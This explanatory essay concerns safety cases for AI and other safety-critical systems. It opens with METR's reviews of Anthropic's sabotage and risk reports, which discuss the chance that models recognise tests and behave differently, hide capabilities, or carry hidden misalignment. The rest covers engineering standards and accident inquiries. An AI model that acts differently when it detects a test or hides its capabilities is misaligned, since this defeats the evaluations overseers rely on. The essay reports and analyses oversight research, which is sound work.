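METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has had much better access to a developer. Since 2025 it has reviewed Anthropic's published risk reports, which argue that the danger from the company's current models is low. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its draft with and without redactions, so the reviewers could compare the public text with the full one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, also used an unredacted copy. Anthropic revised the report during that review, and METR assessed both versions. METR's main disagreement was that the model's recognition of tests might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of its behaviour.

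METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from spring 2026, gives the most detailed account of what METR checked. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and development, so the risk of a catastrophe by that route was very low. It based this inability argument mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because the model scored so highly on most of the relevant tests that those tests could no longer rule anything out.

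The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Respondents who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would both have chosen this answer, so even if every respondent chose it, the result could not establish that the risk was very low.

Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But because Anthropic followed up only with those five, nobody would have found out if any of the other eleven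 had misread the question in the opposite direction.

METR raised two objections to the argument itself. Anthropic had used AI research as an early warning for other fields without arguing that automation would become dangerous in AI research first. It had also considered only full automation, but progress could still speed up enormously if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

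METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of automated research. That is reasonable evidence for a review, but a company deciding whether to release a model does not yet have months of public use to draw on.

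The review led to one definite correction. METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one respondent had not answered, and withdrew its objection on that point in an updated version of its review. It kept its criticism of the survey's design and recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an answer such as "below 1%".

### What closer access revealed

Anthropic's next report, 186 pages long, appeared in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which resembles DeepMind's claim about stealth. It argues separately that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if the models were misaligned. One limitation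 it lists is that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If so, the claims about covert capabilities and hidden misalignment would both weaken, because both draw on tests.

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's Risk Report, with very different access for each. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted its text, but did neither.

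For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff between 12 August and 29 October. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

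The disagreement was about whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of two. Anthropic stated in its public report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Readers of the public report could not have found this out. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further than the review and wrote in November that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

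METR's main analysis of benchmark scores found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

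More access therefore led to better findings but made them harder for outsiders to verify. Anyone can compare the review of DeepMind's case with the published paper and judge whether the objections are fair, whereas readers of METR's November assessment have to trust METR on the most important evidence.

That trust depends on METR's independence. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks this falls well short. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that such ties could disqualify a financial auditor, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever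 authority METR has.

METR's record counters part of this criticism. It publicly called one of Anthropic's central arguments inadequate and disputed a threshold that the company had reason to care about. But METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was low in both reviews, so how Anthropic would respond to a rejection is still untested. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, could also have requested an outside review of the August report, but it had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*.

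Timing limits all of these reviews. The August report covered models up to 15 July, and METR's fuller review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after that cutoff. By then Anthropic was using newer models internally. A review meant to influence a decision has to begin while the developer is still writing the safety case.

### Whether frontier developers have dropped the core of safety engineering

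Feakins and colleagues think the trouble starts even earlier. They call the safety cases that frontier developers and AISI researchers have produced since 2024 "alignment safety cases". The papers behind these cases justify the approach by its long use in nuclear power, aviation and other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if the new cases leave out the methods that made the approach work in those industries.

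Their main complaint is that these cases begin when the model is finished. In effect, developers argue that a model is safe to release because they tested it and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test engines against hazards such as bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm. For a frontier model, the equivalent decisions would include what data to train it on, whether to adopt a design that makes its reasoning harder to follow, and when to withdraw it from use. A safety case should record those decisions and the hazards that prompted them.

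They also object to splitting the case into parts, such as a separate one for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the hazards at the next. They question a suggestion in Hilton and colleagues' work on safety cases for frontier AI, which they read as implying that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for systems of low capability. A well-run organisation seems to matter more when a model is more capable and less transparent. The third countercase against DeepMind reached much the same conclusion, but its authors came largely from the same tradition of safety engineering, so the agreement is not fully independent.

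Defenders of the newer approach can answer that the traditional methods assume things frontier developers lack. Engineers who estimate how often a braking system will fail can draw on years of records for its valves and sensors, and the design stays the same long enough for the estimate to be useful. Nobody has a failure rate for scheming, and a developer may replace a model within months. Engineers also cannot yet reliably predict how a training choice will affect a model's behaviour, so a record of careful choices is weaker evidence than it would be for an aircraft. On this view, testing the finished model provides the most direct evidence available.

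Feakins and colleagues anticipate the objection that AI is too new for older safety lessons to apply, and reply that the lessons still hold. They are right about some methods and less so about others. A developer needs failure data to calculate a credible yearly rate of catastrophe by adding up the failure rates of parts, but not to define severe harm, draw the boundary of the system, list its hazards or state what would make the case no longer valid. DeepMind's case was missing or vague on each of these four points. The last is more urgent when a system's design changes every few months.

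Evidence from training can also make the tests more informative, even if it proves little by itself. Suppose a developer removes material on dangerous chemistry from the training data and predicts that the model will do badly on certain tasks, whatever help the testers give it. If the model fails, the developer has confirmed the prediction and knows the cause. If it succeeds, the developer learns that the data still contained the knowledge or that the model could work it out, and can investigate before anyone uses the model.

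## Whether safety cases improve judgement

Feakins and colleagues hold frontier developers to the standards of industries that have written safety cases for decades. Even in those industries, few researchers have checked whether a safety case improves the judgement of the people who write it, review it or rely on it. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases weak. They work at the University of York, where GSN originated, so they have no obvious reason to understate the evidence.

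Evidence on whether safety cases improve judgement comes mainly from interviews with practitioners, studies of single projects, small trials and accident inquiries. The ideal test would have two teams develop the same system, one with a safety case and one without, and compare the number of accidents, but no company wants to pay for the work twice, and accidents are usually too rare for such a comparison.

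### What engineers report

The main study of effectiveness that Habli and colleagues found is a report for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*. It draws on published work and interviews to collect seven claims that people make for assurance cases, such as that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better and make responsibilities clearer. One of the seven, that assurance cases succeed "where suitable", cannot be refuted, because anyone can explain a failure by saying that the case was unsuitable.

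Habli and colleagues point out that the published work contained very little systematic evidence and that the people interviewed were describing their own practice. Many practitioners think well of safety cases, but they might do so even if writing one only convinced them that the effort had been worthwhile.

Other interview studies are also small. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) is based on interviews with nine practitioners. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) found that 63% of the practitioners they interviewed had used defeaters. Practitioners relied on peer review to decide how far to trust a case, but they had worries about both defeaters and peer review. Interviews can establish what engineers do and what they find difficult, but not whether safety cases make their systems safer.

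Companies sometimes report specific discoveries, which are more informative than general approval. BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for cars and medical devices, found more than twenty previously missed problems while preparing one assurance case. In one, an automatic check of new code did not always republish its results after a programmer revised the code. Programmers had noticed this and were uneasy, but it seemed too minor to report as a safety issue. The assurance case gave them somewhere to report it, though a simple questionnaire might have done the same.

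*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, by Viger, Joyce and colleagues, is the most detailed study of a single project. Four people spent about three months writing a case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. They worked from public documents and listed 105 doubts. CERN's experts confirmed all 102 that the team considered relevant and pointed out six more that the team had dismissed, worded as claims or left out, so the team had found 102 of 108, or 94%.

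That figure is probably too high. The experts were commenting on a finished case, and people tend to think of fewer new items when they read someone else's list than when they start their own. Ten of the doubts did not appear in detail in the public documents, but CERN may already have known about them. The study also had no comparison group, so the same four people might have found as much with a conventional hazard analysis. Three of the four work for a company that specialises in assurance cases.

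Habli and colleagues propose a study that would include a comparison of three ways of justifying aircraft software: a safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log, and the records that the industry's software standard already requires. Researchers would assess how well engineers understood the hazards, then count safety events caused by software over five years. One hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument makes little difference for the wheel brakes of a piloted airliner but reduces events for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. They add that too much formality could do harm, because fewer people would be able to follow the argument. If they are right, rigour is most useful for unfamiliar systems, which would include most systems with learned components, but this is still only a hypothesis.

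### How well reviewers find flaws

In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues tested whether real safety cases contain bad reasoning (*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*). Two of them separately read three published cases, marked every inference they thought faulty, and then agreed on a final list.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
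| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3, of which 1 withdrawn | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The first case included the claim that the design of flight crews' training was valid. Three of the four statements supporting it showed only that somebody had specified parts of the training. In the third case, the authors argued that each region was safe and concluded that the whole airspace was safe, without considering what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next.

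The 29 flaws in the first case include 15 instances of the same bad inference. Reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few, while Reviewer B marked it every time. Apart from fallacies of that type, A found ten flaws and B found three, with none in common.

Neither reviewer was an expert on air traffic or nuclear waste, and both air traffic cases were preliminary. The study shows that faulty reasoning was common in two of the three cases, not that the systems were unsafe. The disagreement between the reviewers is more worrying, because many real cases have only one reviewer. Biologists estimate the size of a fish population by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both. The same calculation for the third case gives 10 × 8 / 4, or 20 flaws, so the two reviewers together missed about six. The true total is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that all flaws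 are equally easy to find.

Greenwell and colleagues turned their results into a list of 33 common fallacies. They planned controlled trials in which students and engineers would look for flawed arguments with or without the list. Such trials are still scarce, and Habli and colleagues call the lack of controlled studies an obstacle. It is therefore largely unknown whether reviewers find more flaws with GSN, CAE or a set of defeaters than with ordinary prose.

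A good trial would need far more people than most studies in this field have had. Suppose reviewers normally find a planted flaw half the time, and prompting them with defeaters raises this to 65%. With one planted flaw per reviewer, researchers would need about 170 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Planting several flaws in each case would reduce the number of reviewers needed. Even then, the trial would measure how well reviewers find flaws the experimenters had thought of, but the most dangerous flaws in a real case may be ones nobody has thought of.

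### Language models as critics

Language models can read a safety case and suggest defeaters in minutes, so researchers have tested them more often than they have tested human reviewers. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, summarises two trials. In the first, reviewers assessed 171 defeaters that a model had written for two safety cases, one for the collider and one for a car's adaptive cruise control. About 52% explained concretely what the problem was, where it was and why it mattered, and about 5% were beyond repair. In the second, eight practitioners used the model while working on safety cases and adopted about 32% of its suggestions. About 30% of the defeaters in that trial came only from the model and about 23% only from people.

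These results suggest that people and models notice different things, but another engineer would also have noticed different things, and the trial did not include one for comparison. The 32% shows that practitioners found many of the suggestions worth keeping. It does not show that the suggestions exposed faults in a system.

Even experts disagree about whether a suggestion is good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) compares two reviewers' ratings from the first trial. For the cruise control, the reviewers gave the same score to the "why" part of 42 out of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Because both gave mostly high scores, they would have agreed on about 57% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was −0.02 for this part and at most 0.44 for any other part.

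Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to rate defeaters, using examples on which the two reviewers had agreed. The software reproduces such ratings fairly well, which makes the ratings more consistent. It does not make them correct, because nobody had established which defeaters described real dangers.

Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 14 works for NASA and found that only eight included any test of effectiveness. Some tested whether a model knew the rules of a notation, and others tested whether it could reproduce published defeaters, which it might have seen in training. Graydon and Lehman concluded that none of the studies had shown the method to work, and they suggested comparing models with a cheaper alternative, such as giving engineers a checklist of common defeaters.

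The models in these trials are well out of date, and current ones would probably write better defeaters. But Graydon and Lehman's main concern does not depend on the quality of the model. Checking a model's list is a different task from searching for doubts oneself, and researchers do not yet know how well people check such lists.

In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) describes asking ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters to the claims in a project report. Each found some that the other missed. They identified the general class of the defeater he considered most important, but not the defeater itself. He found the process "somewhat addictive" and warned that reading the output can displace thinking. He thinks part of a safety case's value comes from the struggle to write it, because that is how engineers come to understand their system. If he is right, a tool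 that helps engineers produce a better document with less effort could still worsen their judgement.

Bloomfield also tried the fish calculation on the two models' lists and got a rough total of 70 defeaters, which he did not consider meaningful. Models with similar training tend to find the same defeaters, which makes the estimated total too low. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence of a complete search than agreement between two people with different backgrounds.

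### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, investigated the accident for the British government and published the Nimrod Review in October 2009.

According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers, the Nimrod aircraft entered service in 1969, and engineers added in-flight refuelling equipment in 1982, during the Falklands War. The new equipment gave fuel another way to escape, and the aircraft had very hot air ducts near its fuel tanks. Investigators concluded that escaping fuel had probably reached one of these ducts and ignited.

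The aircraft had a safety case that should have dealt with this hazard. It took from April 2001 to March 2005 to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and that QinetiQ had supported the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

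Charles Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers. He traced much of the failure to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. When everyone already assumes an aircraft is safe, the work becomes collecting documents that support that assumption, which is why he described the safety case as a paperwork exercise. The flying record was also weak evidence of safety. The years before 1982, when the Nimrod began refuelling in flight, provided no evidence about the risks of doing so, and the later years could support only a limited claim about the risk of a rare fire.

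Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists similar faults that Haddon-Cave found in many of the ministry's other safety cases. The documents were too long and obscure, and major hazards got lost among minor ones. The ministry routinely gave the work to consultants, some of whom might never have seen the type of aircraft they were writing about.

An inquiry like this can establish who did what and which checks failed. Haddon-Cave also concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. This is plausible, but he was judging what would have happened, and he already knew where the fire had started. An inquiry into one crash also cannot show how often bad safety cases lead to accidents. If many of the ministry's cases had the same faults, most of the aircraft they covered still flew safely.

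Haddon-Cave complained of a culture of "paper safety", but he wanted to reform safety cases, not abolish them. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would stop assuming that the system was safe. The Review is nonetheless sometimes cited as a verdict against safety cases in general. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says it named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Reform may be expensive, since the consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case came to more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

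### What reached the regulator after the Cruise collision

Evidence can also fail to inform the people who have to act on it. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her. According to Cruise, the car's software mistook the impact for a side collision, so the car pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath. Cruise had a video of the car dragging her.

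The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise then told the authorities. *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024) reports that the firm's lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and examined more than 200,000 documents. They found that Cruise had intended to play the full video at its meetings with regulators, but that connection problems sometimes prevented this. Fortune (2024) reports that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, because the company preferred to let the "video speak for itself". California's Department of Motor Vehicles maintained that it had seen only part of the video, and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

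The lawyers found no intention to deceive. They blamed poor leadership, uncoordinated processes and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). They were reporting to the boards of Cruise and its owner, General Motors, so their finding about intent warrants some caution. The facts about the meetings are more reliable, because the lawyers could check many witnesses' accounts against the company's records.

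The inquiry was about disclosure after an accident, but a safety case can fail in the same way. A regulator who is shown a video also needs to know which claim it supports or refutes. If Cruise had had to defend a written claim that its cars stay still after hitting a person, the video would clearly have refuted it. Without such a claim, the regulators had to notice the crucial seconds for themselves.

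Reviewers are often in this position even when relations are good. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a study of automatic review, authors may assume that a reviewer knows as much about the system as its developers do, and reviewers may have to search the documents for the argument. A regulator can reduce the risk by asking the developer to state in writing which evidence is least favourable and why the system is acceptable despite it.

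### Whether arguing for safety invites bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attributes the failures to the method. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warns that a safety case encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is, and will look in different places from someone asked to find out how it could cause harm.

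Citing only favourable tests can greatly inflate a reader's confidence, even if nobody lies. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safe system passes any given test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.5. A developer runs ten tests and cites five that the system passed. A reader who thinks these were the only tests will multiply the odds that the system is safe by (0.9 / 0.5)⁵, or about 19. If she started at even odds, she will now be 95% confident that it is safe. But a safe system almost always passes at least five of ten tests, and an unsafe one does so about 62% of the time. If she knows only that the system passed at least five of the ten, she should multiply the odds by about 1.6, which makes her about 62% confident.

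Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, agrees with Leveson about the danger of confirmation bias and cites research suggesting that a safety case free of it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. But a company that follows a prescriptive standard also wants to pass, so this does not show that safety cases are worse than the alternatives. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, an experienced assessor reports seeing no systematic difference between assessments under safety-case rules and those in civil aerospace. He knows of companies that present the same arguments for the same equipment under both. This is only one person's impression, though, and people find it hard to notice bias in their own work.

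Leveson also suggested that companies had pressed for more flexible regulation to suit themselves. Wilkinson replies in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that safety-case rules were neither cheap nor easy to comply with, and that they made companies take more responsibility for managing their risks. This is a reasonable reply about motives, but it does not address the objection about bias.

Defenders of safety cases have three better replies. The most familiar is that independent reviewers can challenge the case. *Assurance 2.0* describes competent outside reviewers as a good defence against confirmation bias, but notes that they are usually involved only occasionally and mostly near the end, when the developer has spent the money and announced the release date. The Nimrod had an independent adviser on paper, so independence helps little unless the reviewers read the documents, see the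 system and can refuse their approval. Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers disagreed, which is also a reason to use more than one.

Another reply is to have a different team prepare a countercase. This answers Leveson most directly, because it gives someone the task she thinks a safety case neglects. For the Nimrod, a countercase team could have started from the claim that fuel can reach a hot surface and inspected the pipes. There is hardly any evidence on how well countercases work. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case wrote three countercases, but many of their concerns had been evident on first reading. The method also requires a team that wants to refute the safety case. A developer who appoints the team, pays it and sets its deadline can easily end up with a weak countercase.

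The third reply is a duty to record doubts. In the example of the ten tests, requiring the developer to report every result would prevent the reader's mistake. At BlackBerry QNX, programmers who were invited to raise small worries disclosed problems they had kept to themselves. But recording a doubt is not enough. The Nimrod safety case did so, in a sense, by marking 40% of the hazards as open, and the project went ahead as if the work were complete. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the claim that the aircraft was safe would have stayed unsupported until somebody investigated those hazards or signed a decision to accept them.

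## How industry standards set the level of rigour

Independent reviewers, countercases and investigations of doubts all cost money, so somebody has to decide how much of each a system needs. Industry standards usually settle this early in development. Engineers grade each function by its criticality, and this grade, called the integrity level, determines the development and checking work they must do.

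### Grading the pedestrian detector

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for the safety of electronics and software in cars. Engineers take each hazard in a particular driving situation and rate it in three ways:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure is how often drivers are in that situation, from E0 (practically never) to E4 (on almost every journey).
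- Controllability runs from C0 (drivers can generally cope) to C3 (fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm).

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into a level from A to D, and adding their digits gives the same level. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total, or a zero in any rating, requires only ordinary quality management.

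These ratings for a detector like SMIRK's are illustrative:

| Hazard and situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian on a country road | S3 | E2, a few times a year | C2, at least 90% of drivers avoid the collision | A |
| Ghost braking with another car close behind | S3 | E3, 1% to 10% of driving time | C3 | C |
| The same, counting only moments when an animal or a cone is also in the way | S3 | E2 | C3 | B |

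Ghost braking gets the stricter grade because a driver can compensate when the system misses a pedestrian but not when it brakes suddenly. The last two rows describe the same hazard, and the grade drops from C to B only because the engineer described the situation more narrowly. ISO 26262 forbids listing situations in so much detail that the grade drops inappropriately, but an assessor has to judge what is inappropriate. Borg and colleagues designed SMIRK for an empty road, where nobody is behind the car and most of this hazard disappears.

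Strictly, these grades apply only to malfunctions, such as a memory fault that corrupts the network's output. They do not cover the most typical failure of a learned component, in which the network works as trained but still makes an error, such as failing to detect a person in a dark coat against a dark hedge. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such performance limits but has no integrity levels of its own.

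### Grading a weapon that fires by itself

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, grades software on a criticality index from 1 (strictest) to 5, which combines the severity of the worst accident with the amount of control the software has. The Department does not use probability estimates in this index because the failure probability of a software function is hard to determine and cannot come from historical data.

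| What the software controls | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It acts alone, and nothing can reliably intervene in time. | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. It acts alone, but independent safeguards have time to intervene. | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Someone or something else must complete its command, and there are redundant safeguards. | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. It informs an operator, who does not have to act to prevent an accident. | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
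| 5. It has no effect on safety. | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index has a "level of rigor", which is a minimum set of tasks. At index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. They can leave out the code analysis at index 2 and the design analysis as well at index 3. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires nothing.

Suppose a ship's gun uses a neural network to recognise incoming drones and fires before anyone can stop it. If it mistook a friendly helicopter for a drone, people would die, so the hazard is catastrophic. The function is in control category 1, so its index is 1. Giving an operator ten seconds to cancel the shot moves the function to category 2, but its index is still 1. If the operator has to pull the trigger, and redundant checks guard against each way of hitting the wrong target, the function moves to category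 3 and its index becomes 2.

The two schemes can require different levels of rigour for the same function. Ghost braking can kill and leaves the driver no time to intervene, so its index under the military scheme would be 1 however rarely another car is close behind. Because the military scheme does not consider exposure, it is harder to manipulate, but it can also require the most work for a hazard that almost never arises.

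A project can skip the tasks, but if the work for index 1 is incomplete, engineers must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal assessment so that a senior official can accept the risk. Representatives of the users must also agree. Assurance 2.0 handles residual doubts in a similar way, except that the doubt here is about unfinished work rather than a specific way the system could fail.

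### Why the task lists fit learned components badly

The grading works for a learned component, but the tasks cause problems. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), a study for the US Navy's ordnance safety office, found no gap in the usual method for rating severity and control, because neither depends on how engineers built the function.

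JS-SSA, a group of software safety authorities from the American armed services, sets out the code analysis for index 1 in *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018). Analysts have to establish, for instance, whether programmers coded the intended function correctly, whether the logic is as simple as it can be, and whether the code contains unused parts or unintended functions. For the ship's gun, they could answer these questions about the program that runs the network, but not about the network's millions of parameters, which determine whether it mistakes a helicopter for a drone.

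Measures of test coverage have the same weakness. ISO 26262 recommends checking that tests run every statement in a program and take every branch. A neural network runs on a fairly short program that mostly multiplies and adds, so a developer could report almost complete coverage after testing a single picture of a pedestrian.

Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that engineers probably cannot complete all the tasks that index 1 requires for a learned function. Until better methods of analysis exist, they recommend reducing the function's autonomy, ideally to category 3. This is good advice if the added safeguard works, but an operator who has to approve fifty targets a minute may approve them all by habit. The function would then be classed as category 3 while operating in practice as category 1. Moving to index 2 also solves only part of the problem, because index 2 still requires an analysis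 of the design. The paper's questions for the Navy include what such an analysis means when even the developers have a limited understanding of how a network works.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics from which ISO 26262 derives, discourages software that uses AI to recover from faults, which it lists as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, the 2010 edition gives no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and recommends against it at every higher level. Developers can still use a technique that the standard recommends against, but they should explain why and agree this with the assessor, which in effect means making a small safety case for the departure.

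### The Navy engineer's fourteen tasks

Another response is to write a new list. Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*, proposes fourteen tasks for learned functions, spread over five stages of development. He works for the US Navy's aviation command, but the tasks are not Navy policy.

The opening tasks come from his earlier study, which used a fictional pair of robots that carry hazardous packages to one person. A network recognises the recipient from the side, and handing a package to anyone else counts as a catastrophe. Before accepting such a network, engineers have to do three things:

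1. Establish that the function is of an "AI type". It is if its developers built it from approximate data, such as simulations, or from a sample of the cases it will meet.
2. Explain why ordinary code would not do the job.
3. Explain why the function needs its level of autonomy.

The tasks that require a team to justify using the network may be the most valuable on the list, since a team that cannot justify it can remove it. The other tasks mostly concern data and testing. Engineers discuss whether the training data match the mission, rank the features that matter for each kind of object, set targets for missing data, and set aside test data before any developer uses them. They also tabulate which objects the network mistakes for which others, and analyse the hazards of the subsystem.

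Nagy defines five levels of confidence according to how many of these tasks a team carries out at each stage.

| Level | Requirements | Architecture | Algorithm design | Code | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "highly confident" | 9 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 32 |
| 2, "most confident" | 9 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 26 |
| 3, "confident" | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 18 |
| 4, "somewhat confident" | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 14 |
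| 5, "minimally confident" | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The totals exceed fourteen because teams repeat many tasks at several stages. The scheme has advantages over the older one because it directs attention to the data, where most of a network's behaviour comes from, and because a buyer can write the tasks into a contract.

But the tasks justify less confidence than the labels imply. A team earns "highly confident" by completing the work, whatever the results. It compares the network's success rate with the rate it expected, but the slides do not specify how high that rate should be. The reserved test data come from the same collection as the training data, so they share its gaps. Ranking features is useful for a radar track, where speed and altitude are separate numbers, but ranking the pixels in a photograph is not. At level 3, a team can skip the analysis of subsystem hazards and still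 call itself "confident".

### Three ways to write guidance

Some standards prescribe tasks, some set objectives for each level of rigour and leave the methods to the developer, and others require a convincing argument and an independent assessor to judge it.

DO-178C, the civil aviation standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives at level A, where a failure could be catastrophic. Someone independent of the developer has to verify 30 of them.

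| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Of which need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |

Between levels A and C of DO-178C, the number of objectives hardly changes, but the number that require independent verification falls by five-sixths. DO-178C is more explicit about independence than the American military guide, whose task table requires an independent review of safety requirements, at every level, only if the customer asks for one.

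The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has extended the approach to learned components. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people (level 1) and systems that work in a team with them (level 2). It leaves more autonomous systems (level 3) for later. Applicants have to meet objectives that depend on the AI level and the criticality of the function, such as showing that their data are complete and representative. In November 2025 EASA published a first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI for consultation. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set out to write a matching process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, beginning with models that stop learning before they enter service.

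UL 4600 takes the third approach. Developers must write a safety case, and an independent assessor checks how thorough it is. The standard lists many topics that the case must address, but sets no acceptable failure rate or required amount of testing. Its preface warns that conforming to it does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

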